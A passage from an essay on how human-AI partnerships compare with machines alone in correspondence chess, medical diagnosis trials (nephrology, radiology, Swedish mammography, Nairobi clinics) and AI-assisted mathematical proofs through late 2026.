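Tournament results make it hard to date the change because strong teams and engines draw most of their games. *The Rise and Fall of the Centaur* gives a draw rate of 72.5% for the 2014 event. At that rate, a team with a true score of 52% against an engine would have to play nearly 700 games for its lead to reach two standard errors. A convincing test would also use the same engine on the same hardware, with and without a person, and neither tournament did that. In games of an hour or two, the teams' advantage seems to have become very small by about 2013, and nobody has shown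 convincingly that it survived 2017.

In *Gwern about centaurs*, avturchin (2018) quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen as saying that the human-machine partnership in chess lasted "barely a decade" and the one in Go a year at best. Branwen thought it should have been obvious that engines would keep improving until the human became a liability.

### Correspondence chess

People remained useful longest in correspondence chess, where they had the most time. A player may spend days on one move, and the international federation, the ICCF, allows engines. In 2016 someone signing as Tim, probably Chow again, cited an interview with the correspondence champion Leonardo Ljubičić and concluded that humans still had something to add.

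*Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), by Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, describes a position where the engines of the day recommended winning a pawn. Edwards could see that the extra pawn was useless, because his opponent could set up a blockade in the resulting endgame and draw. He chose a different move, which led to a winning endgame too far ahead for the engines to calculate. In 2017 he beat the Russian champion with a new twelfth move, prepared before the game, that at first glance appears to lose a piece.

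Then engines began to use neural networks to judge positions, and winning became much harder. The winner's margin in the world championship final had already narrowed. Edwards gives the figure for Hans Berliner's victory, and the next two come from ICCF's *WC24/final, World Championship 24 Final* and *WC29/final, World Championship 29 Final*.

| Final | Winner | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|
| 5th, 1965–1968 | Hans Berliner | 12 |
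| 24th, 2009–2011 | Marjan Šemrl | 6 |
| 29th, 2015–2018 | Aleksandr Dronov | 3 |
| 32nd, 2020–2022 | Jon Edwards | 2 |

The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) found that one of Edwards's two wins came from an opponent's clerical error in entering a move, and the other from a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Of the other 120 games in the final, one was an ordinary win and about 99% were draws. Edwards had spent thousands of hours trying to get an ordinary win himself, and failed.

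In another game, against Sergey Osipov, he planned to force an enemy pawn down the board until the position behind it collapsed. He believed the plan would work, but it needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules let a player claim a draw after 50. He tried something else and drew. He thought slow manoeuvring of the kind he had first planned might be the main hope left for humans.

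The 33rd final began in 2022 and ended in 2025. Uski (2023), in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, noted that the first 55 games to finish were all draws. One reader of the thread predicted that the only win would come from a player who miscopied the engine's move. A month later there were nine wins, because Dronov had died and his opponents were receiving the points. Ten players eventually shared the title. The main difference between them and the rest may well have been that they still had a game in progress with Dronov when he died.

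Humans may still contribute something, but nobody can now measure it from results like these. Perfect play from the normal starting position probably leads to a draw, so a team that understood the game slightly better than its engine would have few chances to prove it. Engines also don't enter the championship alone, so there is no baseline for the teams. *The Rise and Fall of the Centaur* overstates the evidence when it includes correspondence chess among the formats in which engines alone decisively beat teams, since a person who follows the engine on every move will draw as well as the engine does.

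Organisers of engine tournaments get round the problem by starting games from risky, unbalanced positions, which produce more wins. Matches between engines and human-machine teams from such positions could show whether the human still adds anything. But an advantage too small to detect would give little support to the claim that augmented humans come first.

### Why the human stopped helping

The override rule explains most of the decline. Suppose an engine chooses a sound move 95% of the time and its human partner catches 30% of its mistakes. In a 40-move game, the engine makes two mistakes on average, and the person corrects 0.6 of them. The partnership does better than the engine alone as long as the person spoils fewer than three sound moves in every five games, which a careful player can manage.

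If the engine improves to 99.9% and the person still catches 30% of its mistakes, spoiling one sound move every 83 games is enough to cancel the benefit. These percentages are invented, and real chess mistakes vary greatly in severity, but a better engine does leave the person less room for error. Assuming that the person still catches 30% is also generous, because the easy mistakes disappear first, leaving errors that come to light 30 moves later, if at all.

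Time matters because it affects how often the person is right. In a one-minute game, the human's decisions are nearly guesses, and they use up seconds in which the engine could be calculating. With several days, Edwards could research an opening, test his idea on the engine and drop it if it failed, so he could correct a few mistakes while introducing almost none. This helps explain why correspondence players stayed useful longer than players in faster games.

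People could still help by choosing between engines after they could no longer improve on the engines' moves. A person who cannot find a better move may still know that one program is more reliable in blocked positions and another in open ones. This helps only if the programs make different mistakes. As they all became very strong, the differences between them shrank, and Uski reckoned that the 33rd final was in effect 17 versions of Stockfish playing one another.

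Differences between engines later became useful again, but software now chose between them instead of people. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) describes a system that combined up to ten AI players, built from DeepMind's AlphaZero and each trained for a different strategy. When one approach got stuck, the system switched to another, much as Cramton and Stephen had done with Fritz and Shredder. The system beat AlphaZero and did better than it on puzzles designed to baffle computers.

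### What players learned from the engines

Training with computers also seems to have made people better at playing without them. Kasparov observed that children anywhere could now practise at home against a top-level opponent and learn thousands of opening moves and patterns from databases. Bobby Fischer became a grandmaster at 15 in 1958, a record that stood until 1991. Players then broke it repeatedly, and Sergey Karjakin earned the title at 12 in 2002. More tournaments and earlier coaching may explain some of this, but software probably contributed significantly.

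Engines also changed what people were willing to play. Kasparov thought players who grew up with engines were less attached to doctrine and judged a move by whether it worked. The New Atlantis quotes Christopher Chabris and David Goodman, who wrote that elite grandmasters used engines to test their openings and find new ideas.

The best measurement comes from Go. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman Go program to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the program's own choice. A smaller difference between the two meant a better decision.

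Professionals' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried previously unrecorded moves more often, rather than only copying the same moves from the programs, and those new moves became associated with better decisions.

A before-and-after comparison can't rule out every other cause, and the measure is biased towards players who memorise a program's recommended openings. They will score well when a similar program evaluates their moves, whether or not they understand them. Still, an improvement among professionals, who had studied the game since childhood, is impressive. Engelbart would have recognised it as an assistance gain, since training was one of his four means of augmentation, but it does not narrow the gap between humans and machines.

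### How typical is chess?

Chess, like Go, suited machines because its fixed rules and clear results let a program learn easily by playing itself. AlphaZero learned chess this way. According to *The Rise and Fall of the Centaur*, it then played 100 games against Stockfish 8, winning 28 and drawing the rest.

In chess, the human also has no private information. The player sees the same 64 squares as the engine and can contribute only by understanding them better. Kasparov contrasted chess with poker, where players hide their cards. Most work also differs from chess in this way, because the person knows things the computer was never given. A plumber, for example, can hear a leak that isn't on the drawings.

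A reader of Gwern's comments objected that nobody should generalise from such games to all human work. Gwern answered that Cowen and Kasparov had done so when they liked the conclusion. Both have a point. If chess is so simple that we can't use it to predict the end of human-machine teams in other fields, we can't use the amateurs' 2005 victory to predict that such teams will succeed there either.

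These differences are reasons to expect partnerships to last longer in other fields, but chess teams may have lasted as long as they did because few people were spending much money on replacing them during their best years. IBM shut down Deep Blue soon after the 1997 match, and other chess projects lost their sponsors. Gwern thought the human's useful period would have been even shorter if anyone had kept up serious research.

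## Medicine: controlled trials of doctors, machines and the two together

Medicine ought to suit human-machine teams better than chess did, because a doctor can examine the patient and learn things that nobody has typed into a computer. The evidence is also better, because medical researchers often randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI.

Most medical trials compare doctors who have AI with doctors who don't. This measures the assistance gain, but testing for synergy also requires the AI's score by itself. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* defends the comparison because regulators require human oversight and AI's role in clinics is to support doctors' decisions. A hospital deciding whether to buy a tool for its doctors does need to know the assistance gain, but that doesn't show whether the doctors improve on the tool. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot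 in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors had the correct diagnosis among their top three 62.3% of the time without AI and 74.6% with it, after statistical adjustment. That gain of 12.3 percentage points would be the same whether the AI would have scored 65% by itself, meaning the doctors improved on it considerably, or 85%, meaning they did worse with it than it would have done alone.

Contests between doctors and machines do not test how well the two work together. Microsoft's diagnostic tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*. That comparison does not show how well the physicians would have done with the tool.

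The same confusion affects discussion of what specialists in medical computing call the fundamental theorem of informatics. Charles Friedman proposed in 2009 that a person working with an information resource is better than the same person without it. BMJ Digital Health & AI's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) treats the theorem as contradicted by tests in which AI alone beats doctors who have the same AI. Friedman's wording requires only an assistance gain, so those tests don't contradict it. Several trials in which AI gave doctors no measurable help are a bigger problem for the theorem.

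### Doctors who don't take good advice

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, compared doctors alone, AI alone and the two together on difficult kidney cases. The 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists in France, worked through up to ten written cases and listed three possible diagnoses for each. Doctors without AI included the right diagnosis 37.2% of the time. Doctors in the other group answered first, then saw a suggestion from OpenAI's GPT-5 and could change their answers. They included the right diagnosis 57.5% of the time, which was better than doctors without AI but worse than GPT-5 alone, at 77.1%.

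The doctors lost most of those points by ignoring good advice. In 178 responses, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, but the doctor switched to the right answer in only 85 of them. Bad advice turned only one of 69 right answers wrong. Such scepticism would be sensible with an unreliable adviser, but it makes doctors miss many correct answers when the adviser is right three quarters of the time.

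Before they got help, the doctors who expected it were right only 25.4% of the time, about 12 points below the group without AI. They may have put less effort into an answer they knew they could revise, or the groups may have differed by chance. Either way, comparing the groups is a fairer measure of the gain than the rise from 25.4% to 57.5%.

*Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a study by Pranav Rajpurkar's group at Harvard, in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on one standard measure, yet showing them its output did not improve their readings on average. Rajpurkar attributed this to automation neglect, meaning that radiologists, too, gave the AI less weight than it deserved. They benefited most when they were unsure and the AI's confidence was high, but its low-confidence output made their readings worse. He proposed letting the AI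 read the cases where its confidence is high, giving doctors the rest, and showing them its output only when they are in doubt.

But doctors can also trust AI too much. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors made 736 paired decisions about skin disease. The researchers did not tell them that some of the AI's answers were wrong. The doctors' accuracy rose, but so did their misplaced trust in the AI. Doctors need to know when to trust AI, which is hard to judge without already knowing the answer. Simply telling them to trust it more, or less, is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

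### A better way to work together

More careful collaboration can help. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American doctors a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. Doctor and AI each analysed a written case. The AI then listed where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised both sets of diagnoses. Doctors could discuss any of this with it. They scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The AI alone averaged 87%, though the paper's abstract gives 90%, apparently the median. The difference between the AI alone and the doctors working with it could have been due to chance.

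This near-tie with the machine is about the best result for doctors in the recent three-way trials. The doctors who went first scored 75% on their own before they consulted the AI on the same cases, so part of their gain may also have come from having a second look. The AI's help raised their scores for final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12.

A second opinion is most useful when it is independent, and the AI's often wasn't. The researchers checked 58 cases to see how often the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses. It did so in 3% of cases when the AI went first and 48% when the doctor went first. The AI seems to have repeated the doctor's ideas, and the doctor may then take the agreement as confirmation, even when both are wrong.

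In other recent trials, the gain in accuracy ranged from none to very large. MedPage Today (2026) reports that doctors diagnosing joint and autoimmune diseases were no more accurate with Prof. Valmed, an AI system certified by European regulators, but finished each case faster. In a trial by Qazi and colleagues, cited by Bentegeac and colleagues, doctors in a lower-middle-income country first took a course in using AI, which fits Engelbart's approach. Those with AI then scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without. Neither figure is for AI alone, so they show only an assistance gain.

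### The trial that set off the argument

Everett and colleagues designed their system in response to an embarrassing result in Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). In that trial, 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

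The cases had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have memorised the answers. But it had human help even when it worked "alone". The researchers had refined its instructions, and clinicians had already chosen and summarised the relevant facts about each patient. Its score also comes from only three runs through the cases, and its advantage over doctors without AI could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

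Nobody knows exactly why access to GPT-4 helped so little. *Augmentation or erosion?* says the researchers suggested several reasons, including poor prompting and doctors' attachment to their first ideas, but tested none of them. GPT-4 helped more in a later trial by Goh's group, on decisions about how to manage patients. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, it raised the scores of 92 doctors by 6.5 points, though they took about two minutes longer per case.

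The last column below shows how much of the distance from the unaided doctors' score to the machine's score the teams covered.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
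| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

The trials used different scoring methods, so only the last column can be compared across them, and only roughly. The teams closed more of the gap when somebody had designed the collaboration for them. No team in the table beat the machine. If there was a centaur phase in diagnosing written cases with language models, it was probably over by the end of 2023, when Goh and colleagues ran their trial, nine months after GPT-4's release.

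### When the human is the better partner

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues suggests why a good machine is hard to improve on. Across its 370 comparisons, in medicine and many other fields, human-AI teams did worse on average than the better partner alone, but the result depended on which partner was better. Teams beat both partners by 0.46 standard deviations when people alone were better than the AI, but did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI when the AI was better.

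Two experiments illustrate the difference well because both used the same screen layout and an AI that was 73% accurate. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right and people with AI got 69%, so they would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. In identifying birds, people alone got 81% right and people with AI got 90%, which is better than either did alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to rely on their own answer and when to use the AI's.

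The kind of task also mattered. Teams did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better partner working alone when people had to choose from a fixed set of options, but 0.19 better when people created something, such as text or an image. The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, since it comes from only 34 comparisons. Creative work often includes routine parts that a person can leave to the AI, whereas in most of the decision tasks both partners made the whole decision and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the job to each partner in advance. Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no significant difference on average.

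Evidence from health care alone looks similar. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies, in which AI generally helped clinicians, but teams outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* is more optimistic and cites growing evidence that teams outperform either partner alone. However, the first study in its supporting table found that radiologists wrote reports faster and missed less with AI drafts. Those gains over unaided radiologists are valuable, but they don't show that the teams also outperform AI alone.

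### What gets lost between a person and a chatbot

People without medical training have even more trouble using an AI's medical knowledge. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios to act out, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted one of three language models, and the rest used their usual methods, mostly Internet searches or their own knowledge.

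When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* gives a higher figure, 47%, for the control group, which had no chatbot. Participants chose the right course of action about 43% of the time with or without a chatbot, compared with 56.3% for the models alone.

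In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model. So the first loss, roughly 26 points from 94.9%, happened before the model had given a useful answer. In a sample of 30 conversations, participants began 16 with an incomplete description and mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also misread some messages and gave inconsistent advice. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

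The second loss was larger. Participants failed to name a relevant condition after about half of the conversations that contained one. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions on average, of which 34% were correct, and participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Participants therefore did only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. A doctor might have recognised the serious possibility in the list, but the participants were using a chatbot because they lacked that knowledge.

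The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were healthy people paid £2.25, and someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully. Still, the first loss is a reason not to take AI-alone scores at face value, because an autonomous AI doctor would also have to get the facts out of a patient who doesn't know which ones matter. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models simulating patients, these identified relevant conditions 60.7% of the time. But their results barely predicted those of real people, so a system that interviews simulated patients well may still perform poorly in a clinic.

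### Mammograms in Sweden and clinics in Nairobi

In medicine, AI has done better where somebody decided in advance when people should pay attention to it. The best example is MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial of nearly 106,000 women led by the radiologist Kristina Lång. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in much of Europe. In the other group, software scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas for them to check.

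In results published in 2025, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, with almost no increase in false alarms. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused trouble, so the trial's 2026 results on interval cancers are also important. These are cancers found between screenings, and they are often ones that screening missed. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women and the control group had 1.76. This showed that AI-supported screening was no worse, but not that it reduced interval cancers.

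Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes at several points during a visit. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell marks advice the officer can choose to open, and a red alert must be read before the officer can continue. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes two other designs that worked less well. In an earlier version, officers had to click a button to get advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda also tried giving feedback when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change it.

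Korom and colleagues, who work for Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Independent doctors found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with it. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a more rigorous test, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, which randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Expert reviewers thought the officers with AI recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment failed for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of the other officers' patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate leaned in favour of AI but was compatible with a useful benefit or with none.

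Even in this well-designed system, officers left much of the advice unused. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The tool cost only about four cents a patient, though, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

Michigan Public (2026) describes a case in which the pair worked well. A clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said she would have missed it on any other day and credited AI Consult with helping her. GPT-4o reads notes and cannot hear a heartbeat, so the finding also depended on a clinician with a stethoscope.

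In Sweden and in Nairobi, the software automatically examines every case, and people give extra attention to the ones it flags. Nobody has to approve a long series of mostly correct machine answers, which is where the override rule predicts trouble. The Swedish radiologists have fewer mammograms to read, and the Kenyan officers make their own decisions until the software detects a danger. Both trials show that assistance improved on ordinary care, and the Swedish gain came with much less human work, but neither trial tested AI working alone. If the software keeps improving, the obvious next question is whether the low-risk mammograms need a radiologist at all.

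### Skills that fade

Assistance could also make people worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors examine the bowel with a camera. At the end of 2021, the centres began using AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. A common measure of these doctors' skill is how often they find an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it.

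A fall of about a fifth is alarming, especially among experienced doctors. But the study was observational and had no comparison centres without AI, so something else that changed that winter might be responsible. The doctors also examined different patients in the two periods, although adjusting for age and sex did not remove the effect. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to the AI's highlights and become less watchful on days without them. That would be just as bad for a patient whose growth was missed, but it would probably be easier to reverse than a real loss of skill.

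If relying on AI does erode doctors' unaided skill, it distorts the usual measure of success, which is the gap between results with and without the tool. Suppose doctors find growths in 28% of patients without AI and 30% with it, a gain of two percentage points. After a year of reliance, they still find growths in 30% with AI but in only 22% without it. The gain is now eight points, so the tool looks four times as valuable, even though doctors using it find no more growths than before. Trials that compare assisted and unassisted doctors should therefore use doctors who don't yet depend on the tool, and they will become harder to find.

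Skill loss also weakens the preference claim, which depends on people's ability to follow and correct the machines they work with. If using a machine erodes people's ability to notice its errors, their supervision gets worse over time, and nobody may find out until the machine fails. Medical students who learn with AI from the start may never acquire the skill that older doctors risk losing.

Reliance need not have this effect. Professional Go players improved after superhuman programs appeared, but they trained with the programs and then had to play without them, whereas the Polish doctors had help during the work itself. Clinical officers in Nairobi may also have learned on the job. Korom and colleagues found that among officers who used AI Consult, the share of visits in which its first response included a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. Some of this drop may reflect better note-keeping,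 since missing vital signs triggered a red alert. Still, a tool that gives feedback after a person has made a decision offers them a chance to learn from a mistake, unlike one that points to the growth before they have looked.

### Whether the doctor should stay

Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla draw a more radical conclusion in an opinion piece published in JAMA in August 2026. In the version on the Khosla Ventures website, they argue that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five mental tasks, including taking a history, diagnosing and prescribing. Where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, they write, adding a doctor to correct its errors will probably make the results worse. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and doctors lose skills. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes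 their forecast that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for some real medical work by 2030.

Khosla has a financial interest in this future, but his argument is consistent with the meta-analysis and the kidney trial. Its weakness is that the machine's best scores come from written cases, where somebody has already examined the patient and picked out the facts. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, replied to Axios by asking whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. His question is partly an appeal to what patients are used to, and is also a fair reminder that such a patient needs someone to take blood and attach electrodes, though that person need not make the diagnosis.

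A more serious objection, which Ranji raises in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, is that an AI might score higher on diagnosis and guideline-following without improving anyone's health. Hospitals have measured for decades whether doctors follow good procedures, and have learned that better procedures don't always produce healthier patients. In the Kenyan trial, for example, the notes and plans improved but the patients' results did not detectably change. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest effect on rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. A trial that also put AI alone in charge of some cases would need even more patients and an ethics committee willing to approve it.

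## Mathematics: from computer-assisted proof to proofs found by AI

Mathematics is a good place to test Licklider's expectation that people and computers working together would make the main intellectual advances for a fairly long time. Researchers can find out whether a machine can prove a theorem by itself without a trial of 100,000 patients or an ethics committee, because a failed proof harms no one and software can check a successful one step by step. Until about 2025, progress in mathematics fitted Licklider's expectation well.

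### Maps, blog comments and proof assistants

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They worked out that the smallest map needing a fifth colour, if there was one, would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions. They then used more than a thousand hours of computer time to show that none of these arrangements could occur in such a map. Some mathematicians disliked the proof because no person could check all of it by hand.

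In 2009 Timothy Gowers of Cambridge invited readers of his blog to work together on an open problem in the comments. After 37 days and about 800 mathematical comments, they had the core of a proof. Engelbart would have counted this collaboration as augmentation, although no machine did any of the mathematics.

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, which many mathematicians now use, the user states a theorem and writes a proof, and the software rejects any step that does not follow. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches the theorem the user had in mind, so a person still has to read the statement.

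Translating a long proof into Lean used to take people months or years. In August 2026, Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, had a team of Claude agents write a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. People contributed a one-line statement of the theorem, occasional comments on priorities and some encouragement.

A year earlier, AI's own discoveries were more modest. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Encouragement seemed to help here too. Prompts such as "You can do this" appeared to produce better results, though the researchers didn't know why. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert in the right area might have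 obtained any one of the results in a few months, but few people are experts in that many areas.

### Who did what

A mathematician who proves a theorem has usually chosen the problem, found the idea, checked the argument and understood why it works. With AI, people and programs can divide these jobs, and some of the jobs may not get done.

In September 2025 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, was studying the limits of a kind of quantum proof with a colleague. They needed to show that, as they varied a setting, the largest eigenvalue of a certain matrix could not start near 0 and then stay extremely close to 1. (Eigenvalues measure how much a matrix stretches things in particular directions.) Aaronson asked GPT-5, and its first answer was wrong. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), he recalls explaining how he knew it was wrong, getting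 a better answer, and repeating this a few times.

GPT-5 eventually suggested adding up 1/(1 − λ) over all the eigenvalues λ. An eigenvalue of 0.5 adds 2 to the sum and one of 0.999 adds 1,000, so a very large sum shows that some eigenvalue is close to 1. The authors could check that this worked. Without his steering, Aaronson would have been left with a wrong answer, but he also thought that he and his colleague could have solved the problem without AI in a week or two. He wrote that AI almost certainly couldn't produce a whole research paper yet, but could help people who knew what they were doing to get unstuck.

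By July 2026 the human contribution could be much smaller. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). Another polynomial map, which sends (x, y) to (x − y², y), undoes it. The first map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches or shrinks small areas, is 1 everywhere. The conjecture is that whenever a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map undoes it.

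Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Akhil Mathew, a mathematician in Chicago, suggested the problem to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Claude Fable 5 worked on it during the World Cup final, and Alpöge then announced on social media that the conjecture was false. Several independent mathematicians verified the result. The counterexample is relatively easy to verify without knowing how Claude found it, because it is enough to calculate the determinant and find two points that the map sends to the same place.

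In November 2026, little more than a year after Aaronson's exchange with GPT-5, an AI system proved a conjecture that he and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2008. It concerns how often an algorithm has to read its input. If a quantum algorithm reads its input *T* times, a polynomial of degree at most 2*T* gives its probability of answering yes. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that if a polynomial of degree *d* stays between 0 and 1 but varies enough between inputs, at least one bit of the input must matter a good deal:

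*largest influence of any bit ≥ c × (variance / d)ᵏ*

Here *c* and *k* are fixed positive numbers, and a bit's influence is the average squared change in the polynomial when that bit flips. The degree matters because a high-degree polynomial can vary a lot even when every bit has little influence. For example, the polynomial for majority rule among 101 voters has degree 101. If they vote yes or no at random, the outcome varies as much as a yes-or-no outcome can, yet any one vote is decisive only about 8% of the time.

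An ordinary computer can use such influential bits to imitate the quantum algorithm. It reads the most influential bit, substitutes its value into the polynomial, and repeats this with the polynomial that remains until the answer hardly varies. On most inputs, the number of bits it reads grows only as a power of *T*, so a quantum computer's advantage there is never exponential.

The proof came from a system that David Turturean built at the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI). Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* reports that he set the problem and checked the results. The system, running an Anthropic model that was not yet public, found a complete proof on the third day and later improved it twice. The crucial step was a new inequality, which the system obtained by using determinants to pair up strings of bits. It built on earlier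 work by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer.

AI also wrote the Lean code and the first draft of the paper, according to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026). Two independent implementations of Lean accepted the final theorems. PSI had also shown the proof to specialists, including four Stanford researchers who had proved a special case in August. Experts worked through the proof and could explain it. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* reports that Aaronson considered the proof correct but did not fully understand it.

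Two weeks later Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics since 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers greater than 1 is the sum

*ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …*

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers. It has zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and according to the hypothesis, all its other zeros lie where the real part of *s* is ½. The positions of these other zeros determine how well a smooth formula can predict the number of primes. There are 78,498 primes up to one million, and the standard formula overshoots by about 130. The hypothesis implies that the error at that point is below about 550, with a similar limit however far one counts.

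Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. Alpöge admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in those parts and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean code and that two independent groups confirmed it the next day.

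The Riemann hypothesis and the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture are now theorems, and the Jacobian conjecture is false.

| Result | Who chose the problem | Who found the idea | Who checked it | Who understood it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's eigenvalue step, September 2025 | Aaronson and his colleague | GPT-5, after Aaronson's corrections | The two authors | The two authors |
| Jacobian conjecture, July 2026 | Mathew | Claude | Independent mathematicians | Mathematicians can follow the check |
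| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, November 2026 | Turturean | PSI's system, using earlier human work | Lean, then experts | Experts, after working through it |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Alpöge | Alpöge chose the approach; Claude found key steps | Lean, with two independent groups | Nobody fully when it appeared |

A person working without AI may also have come close to proving the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on for almost 12 years. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reports that his former thesis adviser, Brian Conrad, found the draft credible and without major gaps, though still incomplete. If the draft holds up, the partnership produced a proof sooner but was not the only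 way to get one.

### Whose idea, and whose name

The Navier-Stokes problem shows how hard it can be to say where an idea came from. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the prize question was whether a smooth flow can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that thousands of AI agents had worked on the problem in parallel for 88 hours.

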